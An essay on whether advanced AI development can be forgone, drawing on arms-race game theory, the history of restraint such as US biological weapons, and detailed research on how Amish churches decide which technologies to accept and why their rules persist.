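# What communities and states that gave up technologies show about forgoing advanced AI

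## What does it mean to forgo a technology, and why is it thought so hard?

Some communities and states have gone without technologies that they could have had and that others found useful. Amish churches in North America do not let their members own cars. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) restricted firearms for some two centuries. The United States gave up its biological weapons when no treaty required it to. These cases bear on the common belief that nobody can hold back from the most advanced forms of artificial intelligence (AI), because anyone who stops will only lose the lead to someone who does not. People who hold that belief need to explain why the Amish still do without cars. Ᏼut taking hope from the Amish requires explaining what a farming church has in common with a superpower, or with a company that has staked billions of dollars on its next model.

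Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. As of December 2026, the leading builders are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), and Chinese companies such as Alibaba are trying to catch up. Some people want the work to stop because it may lead to superintelligence, a system that would greatly outperform humans at virtually all economically relevant thinking. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that a race between states to build it could cause a war between great powers, end in loss of control over the system, or give whoever did control it more power than a democracy can survive. Senator Bernie Sanders has a nearer worry, the loss of perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years, as Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*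 (2026) recounts. The same essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September 2025 put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition on developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

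Critics of the statement mostly attack its feasibility rather than its desirability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute said that if America stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

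### Restraint, abstention and mutual restraint

Restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop, own or use a technology that is within reach and has real attractions. Matthijs Maas, who works on law and AI, defines it slightly more strictly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), as indefinitely withholding from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. By that definition, the Statement on Superintelligence asks for a delay rather than restraint, because its prohibition would end once scientists agreed and the public consented. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart, because a group's decision to wait may become permanent over a generation.

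Forgoing a technology can mean declining to research it, build it, own it, use it, or release it to others, and a group can decline one of these while still doing another. An Amish family that doesn't own a car may ride in a neighbour's. A government may keep a weapon but promise never to use it first. An AI company may train a model and never release it, which prevents misuse by customers but leaves the company, and anyone who steals the model, in possession of it. A call to "stop AI" can therefore mean several different things, and a ban on release alone would do nothing about a danger that arises inside the laboratory.

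Restraint also takes two forms, which people often confuse. In abstention, one group forgoes a technology while others go on using or developing it, as when an Amish church goes without cars while its neighbors drive. Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which rivals each hold back on condition that the others do too. The states that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 agreed to forgo germ weapons on these terms.

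Forgoing a technology alone makes different demands from forgoing it together with rivals. A group that abstains alone has to be able to live with competitive pressure, the loss it expects if it holds back and its rivals do not. Rivals who hold back together avoid that loss as long as everyone keeps the agreement, but they need some way to find out whether everyone does. Success at one is therefore little evidence of success at the other. We can't infer from generations of Amish life without cars that hostile governments can trust each other, or from a well-kept treaty that any of its members would have stopped alone.

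### What counts as a genuine case

The first test of whether a group has forgone a technology is whether it could have had it. In most cases where people did not build something, restraint was not the reason. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a simple device invented in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it.

The second test is whether the technology offered a real advantage. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. It is hard to think of a target that would have required such a bomb, so the decision not to build it shows little about how states behave when a weapon really tempts them.

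The third is that the group declined for reasons other than cost or uselessness, such as fear of the consequences, a belief that the technology was wrong, or a promise not to use it. This test is hard to apply because motives are often mixed. Verfassungsblog lists nuclear-powered aircraft among the abandoned technologies and gives both risk and expense as the reasons, so they meet the test only partly at best. English sawmills are an odder case. Investors avoided mechanised mills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The mills were feasible and would have been profitable, so cost was not the obstacle, but nobody had decided that England should do without them.

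Strict tests can exclude real cases of restraint. Maas notes that when a state turns down a powerful technology because of its dangers, later observers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Weapons that were never built are also less well remembered than those that were. He concludes that the known cases probably undercount the real ones. That seems broadly right, although he also grants that in some of his cases the people in charge simply thought the technology unworkable or too expensive. It is sensible to ask how fully each case meets the tests, and to distrust any long list that treats every case as equal.

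### The argument from competition

Some argue that restraint must fail because a new technology gives whoever adopts it an edge in wealth or war. Groups differ in what they value, so at least one will adopt it, and that group then grows at the expense of the others or threatens to. The others must either adopt the technology too or lose resources, and perhaps their independence, to the group that did. After enough rounds, on this argument, every surviving group uses the technology, whether or not anyone wanted that outcome.

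The American writer Andrew Schmookler illustrated the argument in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). In his parable, several tribes live within reach of one another, and all but one are peaceful. The aggressive tribe kills one neighbour's people and takes their land. It conquers a second tribe and remakes it to serve the conqueror. A third flees to a remote and undesirable place, and its homeland becomes part of the growing empire. A fourth stands and fights, but to fight successfully it has to copy the organisation or technology that made the aggressor strong. All four outcomes spread the aggressor's ways. Because one ambitious tribe is enough to cause this, Schmookler writes that "no one is free to choose peace", and a chapter of the book calls the four outcomes "non-alternatives".

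Withdrawal differs a little from the rest, because the tribe that flees loses its land but keeps its way of life. A group that mainly wants to stay as it is may find that loss acceptable. Withdrawal is the nearest thing in the parable to successful abstention, but a great power has nowhere to withdraw to.

As evidence, Schmookler notes that civilisations which arose more or less independently in the Old World and the New developed in similar ways. But he acknowledges that many of the changes that made societies stronger against their rivals also made them better at other things, so the trend alone does not prove that competition was the cause.

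Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applied similar reasoning to technology in his doctoral thesis and in a 2015 paper. He wrote about technological determinism, a family of views that stress how much technology shapes society and how little anyone steers it. He was arguing with historians and sociologists who studied inventions in detail and found only people making decisions. They had a saying that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through", a point he repeated in February 2025 on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

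Dafoe pictures selection at several levels. At the lowest, people build whatever they like. But a way of living needs resources to last, let alone spread, so it must eventually compete in trade and occasionally in war. Wars are rare, so a scholar who studies one workshop over one decade will not see this selection, but over centuries they are common enough to decide which ways of living remain. Dafoe's British example is electricity. Britain long relied on small local power systems, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought well suited to its local democracy. In Dafoe's telling, it kept them until about the Second World War, when the cost grew too great and the country turned to a national grid. His main example is Japan, whose freedom to go its own way ended when Western steamships arrived.

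### How much choice competition leaves

Neither Schmookler nor Dafoe thinks competition determines everything. Schmookler says his theory is not rigidly deterministic, and that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not choose its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, but said the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

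There is some statistical evidence that this pressure varies. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, reports that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states, and that changes in the spread of power come before changes in the speed of adoption. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also means that the mechanism is weaker at some times than at others, which leaves more room for restraint than the step-by-step argument suggests.

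That argument can fail at several steps. The technology's advantage may be too small to matter, or may lie in a contest the abstaining group doesn't want to win. A stronger power may protect the group, as the American state protects the Amish, or distance may protect it for a century or two. The rivals may also all prefer to go without the technology.

People can also be wrong about the race they are in. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling the metal. The American bomb project grew out of that warning and aimed to build a bomb before Germany did. But Technology and Society observes that the Germans never mounted a sustained effort. When Germany surrendered in 1945, some of the physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop, but it continued, so competition explains the project's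 beginning much better than its end.

Cases like this are awkward for Dafoe's account. He says that competition works largely through the threats people imagine, and he concedes that a critic could call this ideology. Some critics go further and argue that describing AI as inevitable takes away citizens' power to choose anything else. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history will waste their effort unless they understand accurately what will resist them. He and his critics can both be right. Whether a rival is really racing is a question of fact, and in 1939 the facts were different from what the scientists feared.

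### Joy's call for relinquishment

The question of whether to forgo AI predates today's systems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000), Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put the means of mass destruction within reach of small groups, and that machines might eventually replace people. He rejected escape into space and defensive shields as solutions. Instead, he proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. A reply the next month, KurzweilAI's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic.

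Joy himself recognized much of the difficulty. Nuclear work in 1945 divided fairly well into civilian and military parts, but the new technologies did not, and companies were developing them for profit. Verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, would have to extend to private firms on an unprecedented scale.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, but he conflated two different situations. The decision was an abstention, meaning that the United States stopped without waiting for anyone else. Joy admired it because such weapons take enormous effort to create and little to copy, so a country that develops them is arming its future enemies. Where that is true, a state can gain by stopping alone. However, his larger fear was an arms race among many competitors, and stopping alone offers much less protection against that.

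### Two games

Whether rivals can stop together depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, illustrate the main possibilities.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each is better off confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

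If the two players in the table are armed states, the game becomes an arms race. One scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, casts the player as a defence minister negotiating with their country's main rival over limits on drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister's country already flies prototypes. A limit that both sides keep would preserve rough parity, but each side does best if it presses ahead while the other keeps to the limit. Trust does not help, because a player who is certain that the other will hold back has even more to gain by cheating. Repetition can help, because two players who meet again and again can punish each other's cheating in later rounds.

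The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The glossary entry *Assurance Game* describes two hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. A stag feeds them far better, but a hunter who goes after one alone will probably come home with nothing. Each therefore prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit otherwise. Two rival states are in this position when each would rather forgo a technology as long as the other does, and would race to build it only for fear of being left behind.

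Which game a state is in depends on whether it would rather race on alone or stop as well if it knew its rival had stopped. If it would race, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement needs penalties large enough to change its mind. If it would stop, it is in an assurance game and needs only good enough evidence about the other side. Katzke and Futerman, who call the assurance game a trust dilemma, argue that superintelligence belongs there, because a state that raced alone would still risk losing control of what it built. Roussel and colleagues find that either preference is possible, depending among other things on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be. The same two rivals could therefore move from one game to the other because their beliefs changed, even if the technology stayed the same.

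## How do the Amish decide which technologies to accept?

An Amish church that does without cars would keep its rule whatever its neighbours did, so neither of these games describes it. Contrary to popular belief, the Amish accept some modern technology. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* describes a man in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who has a propane-powered forklift, hydraulic saws and cordless drills, and who checks his voicemail about four times a day. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the historian Steven Nolt describes an Amish inventor who holds patents and runs a shop full of modern machine tools, but does not want a cell phone. Both men live under rules that their own congregations worked out by considering each machine separately.

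The Amish are Christians descended from the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Europe. The Anabaptists baptised only adults and refused to bear arms, and state churches and governments persecuted them for it. In 1693 the followers of Jakob Ammann broke away because they wanted stricter shunning, the practice of avoiding expelled members. Most of the families who settled in Pennsylvania arrived in the first half of the eighteenth century. Nolt writes that by 2015 more than 300,000 Amish lived in 31 American states and eastern Canada.

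The Amish belonged to nearly 2,200 church districts. A district is a congregation, usually of 20 to 40 households, though Nolt says 16 to 20. Each district sets its own rules, with no national headquarters or conference above it. Donald Kraybill, an Elizabethtown College professor who has written several of the standard books on the Amish, counts 40 affiliations, and they often reach different conclusions about the same device. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, cell phones had been fairly common for at least a decade by 2015. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York would not speak into any telephone and asked non-Amish neighbours to make their calls.

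### The Ordnung

A district's rules are called its Ordnung, German for "order", and cover clothing, hairstyles, carriages and leisure as well as technology. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, the Old Order Amish forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, or to take electricity from public power lines. People promise to obey the Ordnung when they are baptised, usually between seventeen and twenty-one, knowing that the church may discipline or expel them if they break the promise.

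Few districts write the Ordnung down. In Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?*, an Amish man from northern Indiana explains that the bishop goes over it from memory, with help from the deacon and ministers. New settlements are the usual exception, because migrants from different places bring different customs. The settlement in Daviess County, Indiana, had a written Ordnung in 1871, a few years after its founding. Kraybill and two co-authors point out that an unwritten code favours older people, who remember more of it. Much of the Ordnung, such as the use of the horse and buggy, needs no debate, so members discuss new devices and old taboos that somebody has begun to test.

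### From a trial to a rule

Members usually try a technology first and leaders rule on it later, Kraybill told the American radio network NPR in the report that Michigan Public carried. Some people hesitate even to experiment. Ben, who owns a deli in Lancaster County, would love accounting software because he finds balancing his chequebook by hand a pain, but he would need a computer to run it. He plans to think about it for a long time and to follow the advice that a person should be neither the first nor the last in the neighbourhood to adopt a new technology.

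Neighbours notice a new device and talk about it, and the district's leaders listen. These are typically a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. If the device seems harmless, they may leave it alone for months or years before bringing it up. Walter Kollmorgen lived in the Lancaster Amish settlement for four months in 1940 while studying it for the US Department of Agriculture. His *Culture of a Contemporary Rural Community* (1942) describes how the Lancaster Amish chose nearly all their leaders by lot from among the members, and neither trained nor paid them. When a problem arose, the deacon looked into it and reported to the bishop.

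Leaders also watch other districts. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* describes a "wait and see" approach, in which one church sees how a technology affects another before taking a position. Churches also watch each other because they want to stay in fellowship with their neighbours, and a district that allowed far more than those around it would put that fellowship at risk. In Nolt's view, this wish for fellowship provides much of the stability that offices and professional staff provide in other denominations.

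Members formally review the Ordnung twice a year, about two weeks before the spring and autumn communion services, and say whether they agree with it. A reader's secondhand account in Amish America's *Council Meeting in the Amish Church* describes one such meeting, where the ministers went round the room and bent down to each member, who was supposed to whisper a memorised reply. The congregation can't hold communion until it is united, so it has to settle any serious dispute first.

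All this makes change slow. Kollmorgen found that important decisions needed unanimous approval, that older members rarely saw a need for anything new, and that an opponent could often block a proposal by calling it "worldly". Once members agree, they regard the new position as "grafted into the Ordnung", a phrase Diane Zimmerman Umble (2003) borrows in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, her history of the telephone among these churches.

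### What a bishop can and cannot do

According to Nolt, a bishop cannot decide for the church whether to accept a technology, because every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. But he manages the agenda of the members' meetings, so he can slow a change by putting off its formal approval, or help it along by ignoring it until it has become ordinary. Kollmorgen adds that only the bishop disciplines members, which gives him some room to be strict or lenient about a rule he can't change. Outsiders often assume that the bishop makes the decision himself. Tenner (2005), in *Plain Technology*, for instance, writes that each bishop allows experiments and then decides whether to permit the innovation.

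How much say ordinary members have is less clear. The man from northern Indiana says that the bishop, ministers and deacon settle disputes among themselves. Elizabethtown College says that leaders update the rules, "usually with input from district members". People raised to yield may also find it hard to oppose an answer their leaders have already agreed on, so ordinary members probably have less influence than an equal vote suggests.

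Leaders sometimes lose, though. In the 1980s many members of a settlement in northern Indiana wanted kerosene refrigerators, but some church leaders objected. According to Dachang Cong's study of the dispute, summarised in *Amish Workarounds* (Ems 2014), many of the churches accepted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop lost his place, and a small group left for southern Michigan. Cong thought the decision kept most of the community together. Few people see a refrigerator in a kitchen, and accepting one didn't change the buggies, plain clothes, field horses and worship at home by which the Amish recognise each other.

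### What members weigh

Kraybill says the Amish ask whether a new technology will strengthen their life together or tear it down. A minister quoted on the website Peaceful Societies similarly describes a council meeting as an attempt to work out what an invention or a new fashion would do to the community. Saving time or labour counts for less than it would elsewhere. One bishop told Nolt he considered it an advantage that a tired horse forces its owner to stop, whereas a man with a car or tractor can go all day.

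The Amish often consider how a technology will affect the family. A book of Amish teaching that Nolt quotes calls the car "hardly wrong in itself" but warns that family members who drive will head off in different directions and lead separate lives. The Amish object to a telephone in the house for a similar reason. Peaceful Societies (2007), drawing on Kraybill's work, reports that they don't think using one is immoral, but they dislike a device that lets unwanted visitors interrupt the household at any moment.

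Nolt thinks the main danger Amish churches see in technology is that it makes people self-reliant. Someone who owns every tool he needs never has to ask a neighbour for help. The Amish think people should depend on each other, and they connect this with *Gelassenheit*, which Umble explains as yielding completely to the will of God and, in daily life, to the church, parents and tradition.

Equality matters as well. Kollmorgen noticed that uniform clothes and buggies hid some differences in wealth, although a large barn or a fast horse still brought its owner prestige. The Amish generally avoid having their photographs taken, partly because a portrait might make one person feel set apart. Finally, the Amish want to stay separate from "the world", meaning the society outside. The Lancaster Amish use electricity but won't connect their houses to the public grid, because they don't want that tie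 to the wider society.

None of these concerns is about whether a technology is old or natural. Tenner reports that many Amish farmers enthusiastically use pesticides and genetically modified seed, which they see as God-given ways to keep their farms going.

### Ownership, place and altered machines

Amish churches ban few technologies outright. Television is one, and almost all groups also refuse to travel by air. With most others, they look for a way to get some of the benefit without the harm they fear.

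The best-known compromise is to use a technology without owning it. An Amish man may hire a non-Amish driver, and a shopkeeper may rent a building that already has electric lights but may not install them at home. An Amish business may use technology well beyond what the Ordnung allows if non-Amish partners hold 51% of it, because the Amish partner no longer controls it.

Some neighbours have found this irritating. In 1940 farmers complained to Kollmorgen about people who would not own a car, telephone or tractor but felt free to ask for a ride to town, a call or a ploughed field. Nolt doesn't think this is hypocritical, because people who hire a driver have given up control and are obliged to somebody else. That seems right, since people will travel less often if each journey takes a fee and another person's free afternoon. But the rule also depends on there being drivers to hire. Amish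 churches give up owning these machines within a society that still owns them, and their members use that society's machines when they need them.

Churches also vary their rules by place. Schools have the strictest rules, and most contain no technology beyond a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. Homes come next, because families raise their children there and the congregation uses them for Sunday worship, weddings and funerals. The rules are looser in barns, looser still in shops, and loosest at distant building sites. A church that forbids a woodworker to use power tools in his shop at home might let a contractor use them on houses for outsiders.

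When a device has both a function people want and one they don't, someone may remove the unwanted one. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite from a related Anabaptist church, created the Classic Word Processor, a computer that handles documents and spreadsheets but has no internet connection, sound, photographs or games. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had traded their cell phones for a box that carries calls over the mobile network to an ordinary cordless handset. The box can be taken to a building site, but it can't handle texts or video, and it is hard to hide. Members accepted that it might also be easier to bring into the house than a landline.

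### The telephone in Lancaster County

The telephone came to Lancaster County in 1879, but rural service spread only after important Bell patents expired in 1893. Umble counts fourteen telephone companies that local promoters founded there between 1898 and 1912. Some farmers instead strung their own wire along fence posts to connect four to six neighbours. Advertisers promised access to market prices, help in emergencies and social distinction. A tract that circulated in the region called the telephone "a sinful network", but some Amish families installed telephones anyway.

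Many of these telephones were on party lines, which several households shared and anyone on the line could listen to. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* reproduces one of the few written accounts of the trouble that followed, by an Old Order man. Around 1910, two women were talking on the telephone about a third, who had her own receiver off the hook and heard them. The quarrel reached the church, where the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Some members removed their telephones, others refused, and the church split, losing about a fifth of its members.

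The same writer supposed that the telephone was not the only cause of the split, and the group that left attributes the break more to a disagreement over shunning. The Amish had accepted the telephone at first and banned it only after seeing its effects. A broader argument now made for the ban is that telephone conversation leaves out the dress, gestures and silences of a visit, and that visiting holds the community together.

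The Old Order Mennonites of the same county went through a similar dispute and decided differently. In August 1905 their bishop, Jonas Martin, told members not to own telephone-company stock, and he preached against having telephones. But in 1907 the eldest and most conservative deacon in his district begged him to avoid a split, and he gave way, so lay members could have telephones but clergy could not. The two churches had much the same beliefs, so the criteria alone can't explain why they decided differently about the same technology, and the difference was that Martin's church cared more about staying united.

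The Amish telephone ban soon had exceptions. Families still sometimes needed to call a doctor or a vet, so several households would share a telephone in a small booth at the end of a farm lane. Kollmorgen saw many of these booths in 1940. He also heard of a feed-mill owner who kept a telephone in an outside toilet near the mill until the church disciplined him, and of a quarry owner who kept one in a shack, listed under a helper's name. The quarry owner caused a serious disciplinary problem when he listed it under his own name, but the church had not expelled him.

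Later business owners had less trouble moving their telephones closer to the shop. Some still print a "best time to call" in their advertisements, such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner will be beside an outdoor telephone. According to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, the Lancaster Ordnung has banned telephones in the home since 1910.

### The car

Kollmorgen explains that the Lancaster Amish banned the car while it was still new, expensive, unreliable and mostly a luxury, so members gave up very little. By 1940 most farmers with good incomes thought a car an absolute necessity, and the ban had begun to cause hardship. Relatives at opposite ends of the settlement lived 20 to 25 miles apart. A young man who travelled a lot could ruin a good horse on the hard roads in 12 to 18 months, and a new one cost $100 to $200. Several collisions had killed or maimed people in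 buggies.

Members had meanwhile found a different reason for the rule. "What will happen to our young people if we get machines?" they asked. A car could take a boy out of sight in minutes, whereas with a buggy he stayed fairly close to home, on roads that his parents and ministers also used, and somebody would soon notice if he kept visiting the pool hall.

The Amish could also watch other churches. Several Old Order Mennonite groups had accepted the car in stages. At first they allowed only open cars without ornament, and never for pleasure. Then they allowed closed cars if the owner painted the polished nickel black. Eventually they dropped the paint rule, and most came to drive as other people did. Churches that accepted cars, tractors and English-language services also had trouble keeping their rules on hair and dress. The Amish took this as a warning, though the car may not have been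 the cause. The groups that accepted it may already have been inclined to change.

The Amish kept the ban on owning and driving cars but let members hire a car and driver for special trips and emergencies, though not for pleasure. The ban also helped to keep the Amish living close together, which probably nobody planned, and this made the ban easier to keep. People who travel by horse want to farm near their relatives, so the Amish bid up the price of land in the middle of the settlement, while car owners tended to sell their land and move to the edge.

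### Lindsay Ems's fieldwork

The fullest recent research on these decisions comes from Lindsay Ems, a media scholar at Butler University in Indiana. For the first study, Ems met five men in northern Indiana in 2011 and 2012, one of whom introduced the other four. All were bishops, ministers or deacons, and together they had eight businesses. One of the men, whom Ems calls Amos, had lost $200,000 with his partners because they were under-pricing the goods in their shop. They weren't sure that a computerised stock system was right religiously, but the others were relieved when Amos proposed one. They installed it with the internet disabled.

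For the larger project, Ems interviewed business and religious leaders in Indiana settlements, using a loose list of questions (*Virtually Amish*, 2021). Ems also analysed devices sold through an Amish trade journal (*Critical Making*). The work took three years and included about 30 interviews (*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*).

One result was the black-box phone, a church's response to a conflict over cell phones. Roughly 100 building crews left one settlement each day and needed to make calls, but several ministers wanted members to give up cell phones, which they associated with secret messages and pornography. The black-box phone was a landline telephone with an adapter that connected it to the mobile network and drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Joe, a business owner, kept his prototype in a plywood box. The phone was deliberately inconvenient.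 The crew shared it, everyone nearby could hear the conversation, and nobody would want to carry it around.

Ems also found that much of the control over technology comes from outside the formal rules. Leaders teach what they consider proper use, people extend old arrangements to new devices, and members treat restraint as a mark of being Amish. Many people owned a cell phone even though their church had a rule against it. Noah, a minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account, and said that how a person used a technology mattered more than whether he used it. According to Amish America's *Amish On Using High Tech*, which reprints passages from the book, good manners require owners at least to keep such devices out of sight.

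Ems sees these people as adapting tools to their work and values, in conversation with family and church, not as exploiting loopholes. That may be so, but the interviews were mostly with leaders and business owners, who help interpret the rules and have the most to gain from exceptions. The interviews also can't show whether exceptions tolerated now will later become the rule. In *Virtually Amish*, a review of the book, Nolt (2023) praised the research but thought following the same communities over time would be valuable.

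### How much of this is foresight?

Amish decisions about technology can be less systematic than some admirers suggest when they describe a council that examines each invention, predicts its effects and then votes. The telephone ruling followed a quarrel. Other bans came early but rested on reasons that didn't last. When churches forbade tractors for field work, members argued that the machines were expensive, packed down the soil and couldn't reach the corners of a field. By 1940 better tractors had solved most of these problems, but the ban remained. The Lancaster Amish rejected electric lights and motors when rural power lines hardly existed. Nolt reports that the argument today is that a socket in every room invites people to plug anything in, but this concerns a world of household appliances that the people who made the rule had not seen.

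The newer reasons can still be sincere. A ban that was easy to keep at first gave members time to see how the machine affected other people. By then the rule was already in place, so they could defend it without having to give up a machine they were used to.

When people tried a device before the church decided on it, the church could usually reverse its decision later. A man whose son joined the Amish church at Belle Center, Ohio, told Amish America about two reversals. The church once made families put away centrifugal clothes spinners but later allowed them. It also allowed small lawn tractors for pulling trailers, then made families sell them after members grew alarmed at how many were on the road. Trial and correction works for machines like these because their harms appear slowly and owners can get rid of them. It would offer little protection against a technology that could do irreparable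 damage before the church's next council meeting.

Business accounts for many of the exceptions. In the early 1990s Amish builders started using cell phones because they were working on new estates that had no landlines yet. Churches had already accepted business telephones, so, as one man told Nolt, the cell phone became "okay 2.0". Many members came to see the comparison as a mistake only later, when phones had cameras and internet access. Leon, a furniture maker and church leader whom Ems interviewed, said that his church had begun to allow photographs on identity documents after travel to Canada started requiring a passport. In such cases the review before communion takes place after people have already changed what they do.

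Nolt says the review mostly reaffirms custom on established subjects, and a district can uphold its ban on home telephones without ever saying how far from the house a telephone has to be. Most members have inherited far more of the Ordnung than they have decided. In an essay from Baylor University (2024), a writer with a cell phone explains why a third cousin, Nathan Yoder, doesn't have one. Their great-grandmothers were sisters who chose different sides when their congregation in Grantsville, Maryland, divided in 1895.

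## Why do Amish limits last, and where do they give way?

When people mostly inherit their rules, the rules last only if their children accept them too, and most Amish children do. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the average retention rate, the share of children raised Amish who join the church as adults, at 85% or more. The college estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, in 3,285 church districts. There were 200 districts in 1951, according to the college's *Population Growth*. The population doubles about every 20 years, although at the latest year's growth rate of about 2.5%, doubling would take closer to 28 years.

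This growth is weaker evidence about the limits than it seems, because it comes mainly from large families. Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff published the fullest recent count in *Population Studies* in December 2025. They used 71 church directories, which covered about 90% of the Amish, according to Amish America's *Study*. Anderson told Penn State that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children. At that rate, a church could lose nearly two thirds of its children and still replace itself. Converts could not make up for those losses, since the two researchers found only 154 in almost a century, many of whom later left.

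The retention rate is therefore the better measure. Anderson also puts it at about 85%, and thinks even fewer people have left in recent years, though the paper mainly covers 2002 to 2011. Elizabethtown College's population figures count only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so a congregation that accepts the car drops out of the total. The total therefore doesn't show how many churches have abandoned that limit altogether.

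### Strictness and retention

Retention varies a good deal between affiliations, which are groups of districts that keep similar rules and recognise each other as fellow churches. Three of the largest live side by side around Holmes County, Ohio. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011) gives their retention rates for 2005, taken from Charles Hurst and David McConnell's *An Amish Paradox* (2010). *Religion and the Family* (Choy, 2016) describes how their rules differ, and Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn’t Know About Ohio’s Largest Amish Community* gives births per woman from the 2025 directory.

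| Affiliation | Limits on technology | Shunning of members who leave | Retention, 2005 | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver | Strictest of the three | Permanent unless they return | 97% | 7.8 |
| Old Order | In between | Varies by district and case | 86% | 6.1 |
| New Order | Loosest of the three | None if they join a "Bible-believing church" | 60% | 5.8 |

Kraybill and his co-authors found a similar pattern across the country. According to the Associated Press' *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, fewer than 6% of children were leaving the most traditional groups in 2013, compared with about half in the most progressive. If the 2005 rates still hold in Ohio, an Andy Weaver mother has an average of about 7.6 children who stay, and a New Order mother about 3.5. The strictest churches would then make up a growing share of the Amish, unless many of their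 members moved to looser ones.

The three affiliations rank in the same order for shunning as for technology limits, so either could explain why the stricter churches keep more of their young people, or neither could. Choy, an economist, credits shunning. He took children who were between 8 and 16 in the 1988 Holmes County directory and looked for them in the 2010 edition, by which time 14.7% had left. The differences between affiliations remained after he allowed for the parents' property, the father's occupation and several other factors. Those adjustments are useful, but they cannot separate the effect of shunning from that of technology limits when both get stricter together across only three groups.

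Lancaster County offers a partial test of whether strict shunning or limits on technology better explain why few children leave. Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?* notes that the Lancaster Amish accept much more technology than the Andy Weaver churches, with whom they are in fellowship, but shun just as strictly. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, cite interviews with 61 Lancaster women in 1962 and 1972. Fewer than 10% of the women's children had left. This favours shunning as the explanation, though the sample is small and decades older than the Ohio figures.

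Where people live may matter too. Kraybill told the Associated Press that conservative groups tend to live in more secluded places, where the outside world seems distant and intimidating. Progressive families already live much like members of related churches that permit cars, so switching would be a smaller change for their children. The groups also differed from the start in who joined them. By Choy's dates, the Andy Weaver churches broke from the Old Order in 1954, and the New Order did so in 1958. Families who wanted strict rules could join the stricter side, and may have passed on that preference along with the rules.

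The Amish affiliations that restrict technology most are more relaxed about alcohol, tobacco and unsupervised parties for teenagers. The New Order is stricter on all three and loses the most children.

Greksa and Korbin's own research, on the Geauga settlement in northeastern Ohio, makes the link with technology look weaker still. About 30% of people born there between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish by 1993, compared with only about 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. Meanwhile, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31% in 1973 to 17% in 1993, and many more men worked alongside outsiders. Some of the younger group may have left since, but most people who leave do so early in adulthood.

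Greksa and Korbin suggest that the outside world changed faster than the Amish did, so the two ways of life moved further apart. Joseph Donnermeyer, who studies Amish populations, made the same point to The Washington Times (2012). He said that a century earlier, an Amish farm had not differed much from neighbouring farms. If they are right, a church can relax its rules and still keep its children, as long as the outside world changes faster.

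### Baptism and shunning

The Amish wait until people are old enough to choose membership, then hold them to that commitment. From about sixteen, young people enter a period called *Rumspringa*, or "running around", when parents and church largely stop supervising them. They become members only when they choose baptism. Leaving before baptism carries no formal penalty, although neighbours may become distant. Many churches shun people who leave afterwards, because they have broken a vow.

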